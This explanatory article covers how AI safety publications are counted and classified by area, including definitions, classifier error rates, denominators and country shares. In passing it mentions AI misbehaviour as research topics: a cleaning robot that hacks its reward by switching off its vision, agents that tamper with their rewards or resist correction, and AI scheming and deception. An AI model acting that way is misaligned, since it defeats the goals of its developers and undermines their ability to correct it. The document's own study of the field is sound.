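# Counting AI safety research by area: how publications are classified and what the counts show

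## What a map of AI safety research is and how to read one

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether through a flaw in the system or through misuse by a person. A map of that research is a count of its publications by area. To make one, someone gathers a large set of papers (the corpus), picks out the ones about safety, sorts those into research areas such as robustness or interpretability, and reports how many papers each area holds, often by year, country or institution. Measuring research through its publications is called bibliometrics. Whoever sorts the papers often sees little more than a title and an abstract. Each paper counts once, so a short note counts as much as the product of two years' work by a large team, and work that a company doesn't publish is left out.

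Such a map is most obviously useful to funders. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) classified the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They argue that funders who ignore what the companies are likely to do may duplicate that work, and that public or philanthropic money might do more good supporting different approaches. They also warn that the count alone isn't enough to choose grants, because it doesn't measure how promising an approach is, whether it could backfire, or which institutions are well placed to pursue it.

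Governments also want to know where the work happens. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, charts output by country as well as by area. A doctoral student choosing a topic can use a map to see whether many researchers already work on it. Critics of the field count papers too. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro, tests whether work published as safety research deals with racial harm.

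### Why a count needs a definition and a denominator

A count of AI safety papers, say 500 in one year, means little unless the reader knows what rules a paper out and how many AI papers came out in total that year.

A paper on making an image classifier cope with blurred photographs counts under broad machine-learning safety, which includes robustness, uncertainty and explanation for any machine-learning model. It falls outside frontier safety, which covers only misalignment (a system acting in ways its developer did not intend), misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems. No outside authority decides which definition to use. When ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory, wanted to track the field in its online almanac of research trends, it found no journal of record and no single AI safety category in the leading repositories. It wrote a definition with the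 help of CSET analysts, who tested it by labelling articles and revised it over several rounds. Other researchers borrow a definition. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes how Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco mapped the neighbouring topic of "trustworthy AI" with keywords from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, so a government agency's vocabulary shaped what they could find.

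The denominator is the total that the safety papers are compared with. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the number of safety articles grew 315% between 2017 and 2022, to a little more than four times the starting number, but still made up only about 2% of AI research. Quoting the growth without the share makes the field sound much larger than it was.

Trends over time need a denominator even more, because AI research as a whole has been growing. Silva's corpus of ten conferences has 6,946 papers for 2020 and 20,160 for 2025, so a topic whose share stayed the same would have almost tripled its number of papers. Silva therefore reports shares of all accepted papers. Percentages can also mislead, because they may be shares of different totals. Delaney and colleagues report shares of the 80 safety papers they found at three companies, so an area's share can fall even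 while its number of papers rises.

### The research areas that keep coming back

A category scheme is a study's list of areas and its rules for classifying borderline papers. No two schemes match exactly, but a few areas appear in most of them.

Robustness research deals with systems that generally work well but fail in particular circumstances. Sometimes an attacker causes the failure with an adversarial example, an input built to fool the system. Toner and Acharya mention small, harmless-looking stickers that make a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Sometimes no attacker is involved, and the system fails because conditions differ from those it trained on, which researchers call distributional shift.

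Interpretability research tries to make a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, understandable to people. These numbers are hard to make sense of, even though, as Toner and Acharya point out, the "black box" that holds them is easy to open.

Training normally starts from an objective that someone has written down, such as accuracy on a set of labelled examples. This works only when the written objective closely matches what people want. In reward learning, the system has to learn what its objective should be as well as how to meet it. This area includes work on human feedback, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training makes the kinds of output they found helpful more likely.

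The method depends on people being able to judge. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems when checking their work takes too much time or money, or when the checkers don't fully understand it. In one proposal, called debate, two copies of an AI system argue and criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge.

Safety evaluations test whether a system has dangerous capabilities, so that its developer can decide which safeguards to use, whether to release it, or whether to continue training it. AI control covers techniques for making a model less dangerous even if it is misaligned. Multi-agent safety covers risks from interactions between AI systems. Governance research is about how national and international laws and institutions should handle AI. Many maps leave governance out because they cover only technical work. Delaney and colleagues exclude even technical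 tools for governance, such as methods that make a high-risk model harder to steal.

The same category name can include different research in different maps. Delaney and colleagues put debate and other scalable oversight work under "enhancing human feedback", whereas Silva separates scalable oversight from alignment training. A comparison of the two on "human feedback" should therefore start with their definitions.

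### Where the category lists came from

Most of these headings come from a few research agendas, which were written to set out problems worth working on rather than to count publications.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers only accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It sorts five problems by where the design goes wrong and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

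Two of the problems start from a wrong objective. A robot whose objective covers only cleaning may knock over a vase to clean faster (a negative side effect), and a robot rewarded for an environment free of messes may switch off its own vision so that it finds none (reward hacking). Scalable oversight is needed when a good test exists but is impractical to apply often. For example, the robot should treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, but it cannot keep asking everyone what they have lost. The other two problems concern learning. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and behavior it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

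Two years later Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a shorter list: specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means defining the purpose of a system, robustness means designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling it while it runs. Robustness covered distributional shift and unsafe exploration from the 2016 list, as well as adversarial inputs, which had no heading of their own in that list. CSET built its introductory series on AI safety around these three categories. It also derived the three areas of its 2022 map from them and from a list of fellowship topics by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

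In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) named four problems. Robustness was again one of them, now with an emphasis on rare and extreme events as well as on attackers. Monitoring meant detecting malicious use and finding unexpected functions hidden in a model. Alignment meant building models that represent hard-to-specify human values and pursue them safely. External safety meant using machine learning to address risks in how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks. They also defined the field broadly, as machine-learning research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The agenda now included deliberate misuse, which the 2016 focus on accidents had left aside.

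Later maps take categories from these lists and from one another. Delaney and colleagues consulted experts and drew their 11 categories mainly from seven earlier documents, among them the agendas of 2016 and 2021 and the CSET map. When two maps both treat robustness or interpretability as a natural unit of the field, they agree partly because they share sources. Silva's 19 safety areas come from agendas of 2025 and include scheming and deception by AI systems, which was not a heading in any of the three older lists.

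*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) was an early attempt to put numbers on such a list. Juric and colleagues added ethics and policy to DeepMind's three divisions and searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their queries until about 90% of the results they sampled were on topic. They found that research rose markedly from 2015 on and that interpretability contributed most of the growth. They acknowledged that they had not read all the papers and that their queries could have made the totals too high or too low.

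### Reading a count with a toy corpus

Juric and colleagues aimed for 90% "purity", now usually called precision. Precision is only half of what a reader needs to know about a search. For example, a corpus might contain 100 papers, 10 of which meet a study's definition of AI safety. A keyword search might return 12 papers, 8 of which meet that definition.

Precision is the share of returned papers that really belong: 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of the real safety papers that the search found: 8 out of 10, or 80%. Four papers got in by mistake, perhaps because "alignment" in them refers to lining up medical images, and two slipped through. A reader who trusts the search would put safety at 12% of the corpus when the true share is 10%. With both rates in hand the total is easy to correct:

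$$\text{true number} = \text{number returned} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}} = 12 \times \frac{8/12}{8/10} = 10$$

Recall is harder to estimate than precision. To estimate precision, someone reads a sample of the 12 returned papers. To estimate recall, someone has to look through the 88 rejected papers for the 2 that the search missed, and a random sample of 20 of them would contain neither about 60% of the time. Looser keywords raise recall and usually lower precision. Silva's first screen is deliberately loose because a second stage can remove papers that the first wrongly kept but can't recover papers that it wrongly dropped.

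Even when the total has been corrected, the breakdown by area can be distorted. Suppose the 10 safety papers consist of 4 on interpretability, 3 on robustness, 2 on human feedback and 1 on multi-agent safety. If the multi-agent paper is one of the two that the search missed, the map shows that area as empty. Recall is then 80% for the whole field but zero for multi-agent safety. Small areas are the most likely to be distorted in this way, and they are often the ones a funder is looking for.

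Some papers fit more than one area. One of the 8 correct papers, for example, might use interpretability tools to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities. If a study gives each paper only a primary label, the single best-fitting area, the area counts add up to 8. If it allows several labels, it counts this paper twice and the total is 9. Delaney and colleagues used the single best fit, so an area whose methods are mostly used in other people's projects will look smaller than it is.

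Instead of using keywords, a researcher can have an algorithm group the 100 papers by their references. Each group, called a citation cluster, contains papers that cite one another heavily. If one cluster holds 9 papers, 7 of them about safety, counting the whole cluster gives a precision of 78% and a recall of 70%. Clusters can catch safety papers that use unusual words, but they miss papers that mostly cite work outside the cluster. Toner and Acharya note, for example, that reward learning work that uses deep reinforcement learning may land in a cluster on ordinary deep reinforcement learning.

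### The main studies

Three more studies appeared in 2025. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller examined conference papers on safety and ethics together. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compares companies with universities. *AI Safety for Everyone* is a systematic review, a literature survey that follows a search procedure fixed in advance.

| Study | Year | Corpus | Sorting method |
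|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | 2020 | Papers from 1985 to 2019 in three literature databases | Keyword queries for each area |
| Toner and Acharya | 2022 | CSET's merged collection of scholarly literature | Citation clusters, found by keyword and screened by hand |
| Delaney and colleagues | 2024 | Papers by three AI companies, January 2022 to July 2024 | Reading by hand, one primary label per paper |
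| *AI Safety for Everyone* | 2025 | Published literature on AI safety | Systematic review with a bibliometric overview |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | 2025 | Company and university papers on generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | Eight safety and reliability categories |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2025 | Conference papers | 216 hand-picked keywords, then a language model |
| Silva | 2026 | 69,290 papers from ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 | Language models in two stages |

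## Deciding which papers count as AI safety

The definitions of AI safety in use all include research on aligning a system with human intentions. They differ mostly in whether they also include research on blurred photographs, tools that explain a model's output, methods that keep personal data private, and work on social bias.

### Three definitions and four borderline topics

ETO's definition is the widest. It covers research that helps AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. ETO made it deliberately broad to include many plausible views of what safety is. Research on robustness and explainability counts for any kind of model. Research on social bias also counts, because of how ETO interprets "intended functions". Designers seldom write down everything they intend, so ETO assumes that they don't intend anything a reasonable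 outsider would condemn. A credit-scoring system that illegally discriminates by race is therefore not performing its intended function, and research on fixing it is safety research. ETO excludes philosophical arguments about what fairness ought to mean, bibliometric studies, research agendas and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the source of many category lists, is a research agenda, so ETO ordinarily wouldn't count it.

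Broad machine-learning safety, which is closer to the 2021 agenda of Hendrycks and colleagues, covers even small models with one narrow job. Toner and Acharya's largest robustness cluster has 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples, and they judged about 96% of them relevant. Work on explanation tools also counts, and one of their interpretability clusters has 1,483 papers on extracting decision rules from neural networks.

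Under this definition, social bias usually falls outside AI safety. Roytburg and Miller, who took their safety keywords from surveys built around the five problems of 2016, put fairness under ethics. Privacy has no standard classification. Toner and Acharya didn't search for it. Roytburg and Miller treat AI security as a field adjacent to safety, and one example they give of it is a language model with differential privacy, a technique that limits what anyone can learn about one person in the training data.

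Whether a paper counts as frontier safety depends largely on the kind of system it studies. Silva classifies robustness work as safety research if it concerns a large language model, but as reliability research if it concerns a narrow vision model. Interpretability counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if the work uses a toy model. Explanations meant for people affected by a decision belong to ethics, and after-the-fact explanations of narrow models belong to reliability. Privacy-preserving training is ethics, but attacks that extract training data from large language models are safety. Bias in a language model is also ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a frontier safety problem, for example through red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults). Delaney and colleagues also use a narrow definition, limited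 to making systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks.

| Topic | ETO | Broad machine-learning safety | Frontier safety, by Silva's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of vision models | In | In | Out (reliability) |
| Explanation tools | In | In | In if they give general insight into models; otherwise reliability or ethics |
| Privacy | Mostly out | No settled rule | Private training out (ethics); data-extraction attacks on language models in |
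| Social bias | In | Usually out (ethics) | Out (ethics), unless studied mainly as a frontier safety problem |

ETO is less likely to count public policy research, even when it discusses AI safety, whereas Silva's safety class has separate headings for policy and strategy. Some papers could therefore meet Silva's narrow definition but not ETO's broad one.

### ETO's classifier and its errors

ETO trained a classifier to imitate people applying its definition of AI safety. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of these articles using the same written definition, and the two groups agreed on only 75% of them.

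The team then added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and wrote 83 rough rules for guessing whether an article was about safety. Most of the rules were based on keywords, phrases or ranges of publication years. The team combined the rules' guesses into provisional labels for the training articles, then trained a statistical model (logistic regression) on those labels. An article is counted as safety research only if this model and a separate AI classifier both accept it.

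On articles that people had labelled, the safety classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. ETO acknowledges the false positives and asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates. Its total for 2018 to 2023 is about 45,000 articles, which can be corrected in the same way as the toy corpus:

$$45{,}000 \times \frac{0.731}{0.798} \approx 41{,}000$$

At these rates, about 12,000 of the 45,000 articles are not about AI safety, and about 8,000 AI safety articles are missing. These errors largely cancel in the total but may not cancel within individual topics.

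These rates probably do not hold across AI research as a whole. ETO took some of its labelled articles from conferences and workshops relevant to safety. Judging by its published accuracy scores, roughly three in ten test articles were about safety, compared with perhaps one in fifty in the wider literature. When safety papers are that rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false positives than real safety papers. But an ordinary paper on image compression is much easier to reject than a workshop paper that only just falls outside AI safety. Precision in the full corpus could therefore be higher or lower than 73%.

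The rules about publication years would also account for some of the growth that ETO measures if they made newer articles more likely to get a provisional safety label.

### How 312% growth fits with a 2% share

According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the annual number of safety articles grew 312% between 2018 and 2023, with an especially large jump in the final year. Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research, which ETO explains was growing too.

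The 2% figure is right, but safety research may still have grown faster than AI research as a whole. The 2% covers the whole period, while the growth figure compares the last year with the first. Suppose, with invented annual figures, that AI research doubled from 250,000 articles in 2018 to 500,000 in 2023, and safety articles rose from 3,300 to 13,600, an increase of 312%. Safety's share would have doubled from 1.3% to 2.7%. With steady growth in between, the six years together would include about 45,000 safety articles out of 2.2 million, or 2.1%, so about 2% for the whole period is compatible with a share that doubled. The 2% figure also changes slowly between editions, because consecutive editions share five of their six years.

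The newer Almanac figures cover 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the world total, and 6,772 with Chinese authors, 12%. Dividing either count by its share gives a world total of about 56,000. Germany, the United Kingdom and India follow with between 2,300 and 2,600 each. Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles of any institution, 646, ahead of Tsinghua University with 588.

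ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* allows a rough estimate of safety's share of AI research. It counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine over the same years, or roughly 10% of English-language AI research. That implies about 2 million English-language AI articles and a safety share nearer 3% than 2%, though both inputs are rounded. ETO also counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models in those years, over twice its implied total for safety.

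### Why the American share went from 40% to 21%

Across three editions of ETO's figures the American share of safety articles has halved.

| Years covered | Safety articles | American share | American articles | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | About 12,000 | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | About 13,500 | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% |

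The American article counts in the first two rows and the world total in the last row are calculated from the shares. Under the counting rule in ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac, an article counts once for every country where at least one of its authors has an affiliation. An article that lists no affiliation stays in the world total but may be left out of the country counts. The American share is therefore a share of all articles, including those with no known country, so gaps in the data lower it.

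The fall from 40% to 30% has no documented cause. ETO's log of major changes lists no change between those editions in how it assigns authors to countries. A real shift in who does the research doesn't seem enough to explain the fall either. The later period only replaces 2017 with 2023, yet the total rose by about 15,000 articles and the American count by only about 1,500. Almost all the extra articles would have to come from other countries, but China's share stayed at 12% and Europe's fell from 19% to 18%.

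Missing affiliations are the most likely explanation for the fall in the American share. ETO warns that its data for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete, and a batch of new articles with no country listed would lower that share. It would also lower the Chinese and European shares, so if this explanation is right, Chinese and European output must have grown enough to hide the effect. One of ETO's remarks complicates this inference. ETO describes the American drop among the most-cited articles as a couple of percentage points relative to European authors, although its two posts give American shares of 58% and 44%. ETO may have been comparing the new figures with a revised version of the old ones.

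A documented change of method may have contributed to the fall from 30% to 21%. In October 2025 ETO replaced its suppliers' affiliation data with the results of its own matching system. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that this added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, and warns that some publication counts went down. ETO also removed the Web of Science database and lost about 7% of its publications as a result. It found the loss roughly even across regions, so this should have had little effect on national shares.

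The revision seems to have mattered, because the number of American articles fell from about 13,500 to 11,829 when it should have risen under a fixed method. The newer period replaces 2018 with 2024, and American output grew 66% between 2019 and 2024. A uniform loss of 7% would have left about 12,600 articles, before adding any for the extra growth.

The field also changed. In the 2019–2024 edition, where ETO applied one method to every year, American output grew the most slowly among the top ten countries. Chinese output grew 365% and Indian output 1,481%. The ratio of Chinese to American articles was about 2.8 times as high at the end of the period as at the start.

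Missing affiliations remain a large problem even after the revision. The counts for the top ten countries add up to 31,796, with international collaborations counted more than once. That leaves at least 24,000 articles with no recorded author from any of the ten. Japan is tenth with 931, so it would take another 26 countries as productive as Japan to account for them. Many of these articles must have no country recorded. The growth rates within the latest edition, rather than the series 40, 30, 21, are the figures to use for judging whether American researchers are losing ground.

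### The same papers under two definitions

ETO's totals can't show how much the definition matters, because nobody has applied a different one to the same articles. Silva comes close to doing this for conference papers. Using title, venue and year, Silva matched 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had already labelled, or 79% of those in the venues the two studies share. Both studies used language models to apply the labels. This table converts Silva's percentages into numbers of papers.

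| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Safety for Silva | Reliability | General machine learning | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 514 | 583 | 604 | 181 |
| Explainability | 344 | 66 | 153 | 62 | 63 |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 98 | 94 | 201 | 1,696 |

(The last row is two papers short because of rounding.)

The two studies mostly agree about which papers are ethics papers, but they disagree about most safety papers. Of the 1,882 papers that one study classifies as safety, the other classifies only 514 (27.3%) as safety, 31.0% as reliability, 32.1% as general machine learning and 9.6% as ethics.

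Silva attributes this to the definitions. Roytburg and Miller use a broad definition, machine-learning safety, which includes verification (checking that a system meets a stated requirement). Silva puts most of what that definition adds in a separate reliability class, which is why that class contains 583 papers.

Silva says that the 604 papers in general machine learning use safety vocabulary in another sense. In conservative reinforcement learning, for example, "conservative" describes a cautious way of learning from data. Even a supporter of the broad definition might not want some of these papers. Silva suggests that readers who prefer that definition can add the reliability class to the safety class, which raises agreement from 514 papers to 1,097, or 58% of the 1,882. The remaining 785 still don't match, so the broad definition can't fully explain the disagreement. Errors in the labels,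 or different ideas of what a paper's main contribution is, probably account for some of the rest.

The share of papers that count also varies by venue. Silva's ethics or safety classes include 96.6% of the matched papers at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, but only 37.3% at NeurIPS, a large general machine-learning conference. The wording of the borderline rules determines far more cases at a general conference than at a specialised ethics conference, where most papers count under almost any definition.

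The comparison uses Silva's first screen, which was deliberately loose, so the final safety class is smaller than these counts suggest. It also includes only papers that Roytburg and Miller had kept, so it can't show which frontier safety papers they missed.

### What the headline shares divide by what

Three estimates put safety's share of AI research at under 1%, about 2% and 6.4%. Silva's is the highest. Definitions alone don't explain the differences, because from them we would expect ETO's figure to be the highest and Silva's to be much lower.

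| Share | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | Papers in citation clusters where safety work is concentrated | AI research as a whole |
| About 2% | About 45,000 articles that ETO's classifier accepted under a very broad definition | English-language AI articles of all kinds, 2018–2023 |
| 6.4% | 1,282 frontier safety papers | 20,160 main-track papers at ten conferences in 2025 |

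The lowest figure comes from the cluster method, which misses scattered papers. Toner and Acharya ended up with eight clusters holding 15,197 papers.

Much of the gap between 2% and 6.4% comes from the dates covered. Silva's 6.4% is for 2025 alone, the year with the highest share. Over all six years, Silva found 2,182 safety papers among 69,290, or 3.1%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the denominator. Silva counted papers from ten selective conferences, which are a small and unusual part of AI research, whereas ETO's total includes every English-language article its AI classifier accepts, such as a hospital team's study of automated scan reading.

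Roytburg and Miller's corpus is a useful check because it combines a broad definition with conference papers. By their keyword scores, 2,874 of 102,329 papers (2.8%) were purely about safety. This share is slightly below Silva's six-year figure, even though their definition is wider. Their corpus has no 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML, another large machine-learning conference, so it is missing many papers from the year when safety papers were most common. It also includes workshop papers and demonstrations, which Silva left out.

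The share can be higher still with a different denominator. In a study of leading companies and universities, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counts 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI, or 12.5%. The share also varies by country. Citing ETO's first edition, the news outlet Semafor reported in 2024 that safety made up 5% of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, but 1% of those by Chinese authors.

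None of these figures is wrong, but a claim that safety research rose "from 2% to 6.4%" of the field would be, because the two percentages come from different studies.

### Should the definition be broad or narrow?

Semafor noted in the same report that some people in the field had criticized the widening of "AI safety" to include problems such as bias, while others had praised it. They disagree partly about measurement and partly about which harms deserve attention.

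ETO argues for a broad definition of AI safety because it makes the count useful to readers who hold many different views. Other arguments for breadth are about harm. Roytburg and Miller describe what they call the distraction argument, which holds that concern with unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from harms that are already happening, often to marginalised communities. Someone who accepts this won't want a count of safety research that leaves those harms out. Silva argues that the usual line between catastrophe and bias depends on who gets hurt and has little to do with severity. Some developers already draw it differently. Silva notes that the chip maker NVIDIA's risk framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and the AI company Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes.

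Readers can learn little from a broad total about how much research addresses any particular risk. A funder worried about loss of control might conclude from a count of 45,000 articles that plenty of people are working on the problem, when many of the articles could be about image classifiers or credit scores. ETO cautions that readers with a more specific idea of safety, such as a concern with longer-term risks, may have a different body of research in mind. Under a broad definition, ordinary improvements in reliability can also be mistaken for progress on safety, which is one reason Silva distinguishes the two.

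Silva uses the narrow definition mainly because it matches the risks that trigger action under the leading developers' frameworks. If those frameworks influence which tests get built and which research gets funded, it makes sense to count the research that fits them. One objection is that this lets companies decide what safety is. Silva shares this concern and notes that companies designed the frameworks internally, not through public deliberation. Silva adopts the frameworks' definition to examine what it leaves out.

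If the classification rules send most work on social bias to ethics, a finding that research on race counts as ethics is partly a result of those rules. Silva acknowledges this risk of circular reasoning and therefore relies on measures that don't depend on the label, such as the words an abstract uses for the harm and the conference where the paper appeared. Anyone else who uses a narrow definition of AI safety to show that the field ignores a topic needs a similar check.

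The narrow rules also treat similar work unequally. Interpretability research on a toy model can count as safety research because its insights may be general, but robustness research on a small vision model counts as reliability research, though some of its lessons may be general too. Robustness work counts as safety mainly when it concerns language models or agents, so the rules exclude a 2020 paper on attacking the image models of its day and include a 2025 paper on attacking a chatbot. Part of the rise from 0.5% to 6.4% may reflect researchers moving the same kind of work to a new kind of system. Defenders of the narrow definition can answer that the new systems are the ones that pose the risks, so the count should rise when researchers turn to them. That answer is fair if the count is meant to measure how much work addresses today's most capable models, but weaker if it is meant to measure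 how many people work on robustness.

Whether to count borderline topics matters less when a study labels them separately. Readers of Silva's data can include or exclude the reliability class. ETO's classifier only labels each article as AI safety or not, so readers can't remove the bias papers from its 45,000 articles without reclassifying the articles.

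## Choosing where to look for papers

Researchers can apply a definition of AI safety only to the papers they have collected, and there is no obvious place to collect safety papers because the field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) therefore drew their safety papers from an earlier review and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. For AI ethics, which has two large conferences of its own, they took every paper from both, 1,775 in all.

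Most corpora come from one or more of the following sources.

| Source | What it captures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Merged bibliographic databases | Formal publications from many fields and publishers, usually with author affiliations | Forum posts, most company web pages, many of the newest articles |
| Conference main tracks | Every accepted paper for a given year | Workshops, journals, anything its authors never submitted |
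| arXiv, an open repository of papers | Preprints, often months before formal publication | Forum posts, and articles whose authors post no preprint |
| Company websites | Technical reports, research posts, test results for new models | Research that companies keep unpublished |
| Research forums | Early ideas, theory, criticism, negative results | Most academic research |
| Publications in other languages | Work that English search terms can't find | The same researchers' papers in English |

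### Which research areas each source loses

Merged databases work well for comparing countries because they record affiliations and cover enough AI research to calculate what share of it is about safety. They miss the most work in areas where researchers don't publish formally.

Conference proceedings also give a clear denominator. *Brainrot* (2026) reports a keyword search of titles and abstracts at leading AI venues. The search found more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025 (about 12% of all papers), up from about 600 (9%) in 2022. The 2025 share is nearly twice Silva's for the same year, although both studies used top conferences. Conferences favour finished experiments, so counts based on them probably underrepresent policy work, long theoretical arguments and half-developed ideas the most.

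Leaving out arXiv undercounts new areas the most. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews research on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The number of studies rose sharply only from 2024, and 35 of the 112 selected for the review were arXiv preprints. A search limited to journals and proceedings could have missed nearly a third of the studies.

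Company websites matter most for safety evaluations and safeguards. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) notes that OpenAI's 60-page system cards, which describe a model's tests and protections, now contain much of the company's public safety work.

A count that leaves out online forums will miss much of the theoretical work. The main forums are LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers post and discuss work without formal peer review. An early study, *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022), used an algorithm to sort 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers into five clusters. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, so a count of arXiv alone would have included only a quarter of the items and made the field look much more applied. But forum totals depend heavily on how often a few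 people write, since six researchers had more than 60 articles each.

Much less is known about publications in languages other than English. ETO's estimate of safety's share of AI research uses English-language articles. Toner and Acharya used Chinese keywords as a check, but none of these studies shows which areas would be larger if a map included everything published in Chinese. Governance plausibly would be, since people often write about national law in the national language. Arb Research describes several Chinese companies but lists no outputs from them, though it says that academic safety research in China is growing.

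### A systematic review of peer-reviewed work

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh relied mainly on peer-reviewed research. They searched the titles, abstracts and author keywords in Web of Science and Scopus, two databases that cover many disciplines. To match, a paper needed three kinds of term:

$$\text{AI term} \;\wedge\; (\text{safe*} \vee \text{robust*} \vee \text{align*}) \;\wedge\; \text{life-cycle term}$$

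The AI terms included "machine learning" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The life-cycle terms referred to designing, deploying, operating or retiring a system, and included common words such as "model" and "data". An asterisk in a search term stands for any ending, so the query finds "alignment" but not "misalignment", and "safety" but not "unsafe". It finds an interpretability paper only if the authors also mention safety, robustness or alignment.

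The query looks too broad to return only the reported 2,666 papers, because "robust" and "model" are common words in machine learning. Anyone who repeats the search may get far more.

They added 117 papers by snowball sampling, which here meant following citations outward from 11 influential papers. They also used this method to catch important preprints. They then screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept 383, about 14% of the total. They excluded a paper if it wasn't mainly about AI, if its stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI, or if its contribution applied only to one narrow use. Under the motivation rule, one paper can be kept and another with the same method excluded, depending on whether the authors present the method as a way to make AI safe or just as a way to improve accuracy.

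Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. From most to least frequent, these were:

1. noise and outliers in data
2. lack of monitoring, which includes opaque models
3. system misspecification, or misunderstanding what a system is for
4. lack of control enforcement, which includes goals that conflict with human preferences
5. unsafe exploration
6. adversarial attacks
7. non-stationary distributions, meaning conditions that change over time
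8. undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction

Papers that directly discuss existential risk fall into the smallest group. The most common kind of work was developing and testing algorithms. About 10% of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the tradition of engineering safety and object to treating it mainly as a project about existential risk.

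The review is good evidence that a large body of peer-reviewed research deals with immediate safety problems. It is weaker evidence of how large that body is compared with work on existential risk, because searching for "robust" brings in papers on noisy data, and leaving out forums removes much of the theoretical work on how advanced systems might behave. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge leaving out forums and most preprints, and ask readers to interpret the findings with caution.

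The search ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT and before that December's NeurIPS conference. According to Silva's figures, four large machine-learning conferences accepted 52,977 papers between 2020 and 2025, 57% of them at meetings held after the search date. In 2026, the review is useful as a history of the field before most research on large language models, but it doesn't show current priorities.

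For their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended the search to 9 July 2025 and added preprints from 35 laboratories and researchers, because new safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts. The safety corpus grew from 383 papers to 1,780. Since they changed the dates and the sources together, this increase doesn't show that the field grew. They also took the list of laboratories and researchers from earlier surveys, which favours groups that were already well known.

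### A review that includes blog posts

Arb Research, a research consultancy, made nearly the opposite choice. Its review covers technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects, published between 30 November 2024 and 30 November 2025. It leaves out misuse and policy. The review's *Methodology* page lists the sources:

- every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract
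- all papers by about 120 safety researchers
- all Alignment Forum posts, and all LessWrong posts about AI
- other people's collections of links, a year of Twitter posts, and several conferences and workshops

This produced about 3,300 candidate links. A language model filtered and sorted them, but it left things out, so the reviewers went through the filtered list by hand and reclassified the links. The published review has about 800 links under roughly 70 research agendas. An agenda here is a line of work whose researchers share methods, aims or leaders, so it is narrower than most research areas in other maps.

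Adding up the outputs listed under each agenda gives 772, plus 54 listed separately under companies.

| Group of agendas | Listed outputs | Largest agenda in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 202 | Sparse coding (44) |
| Evaluations | 183 | Red-teaming (57) |
| Training methods, control and monitoring | 106 | Control (22) |
| Theory | 65 | Three agendas with 10 each |
| Model psychology | 64 | Emergent misalignment (17) |
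| Multi-agent work | 62 | Alternatives to aligning a single agent (13) |
| Goal robustness | 28 | Safety of reinforcement learning (11) |
| Using AI to solve alignment | 25 | AI systems supervising other AI systems (8) |
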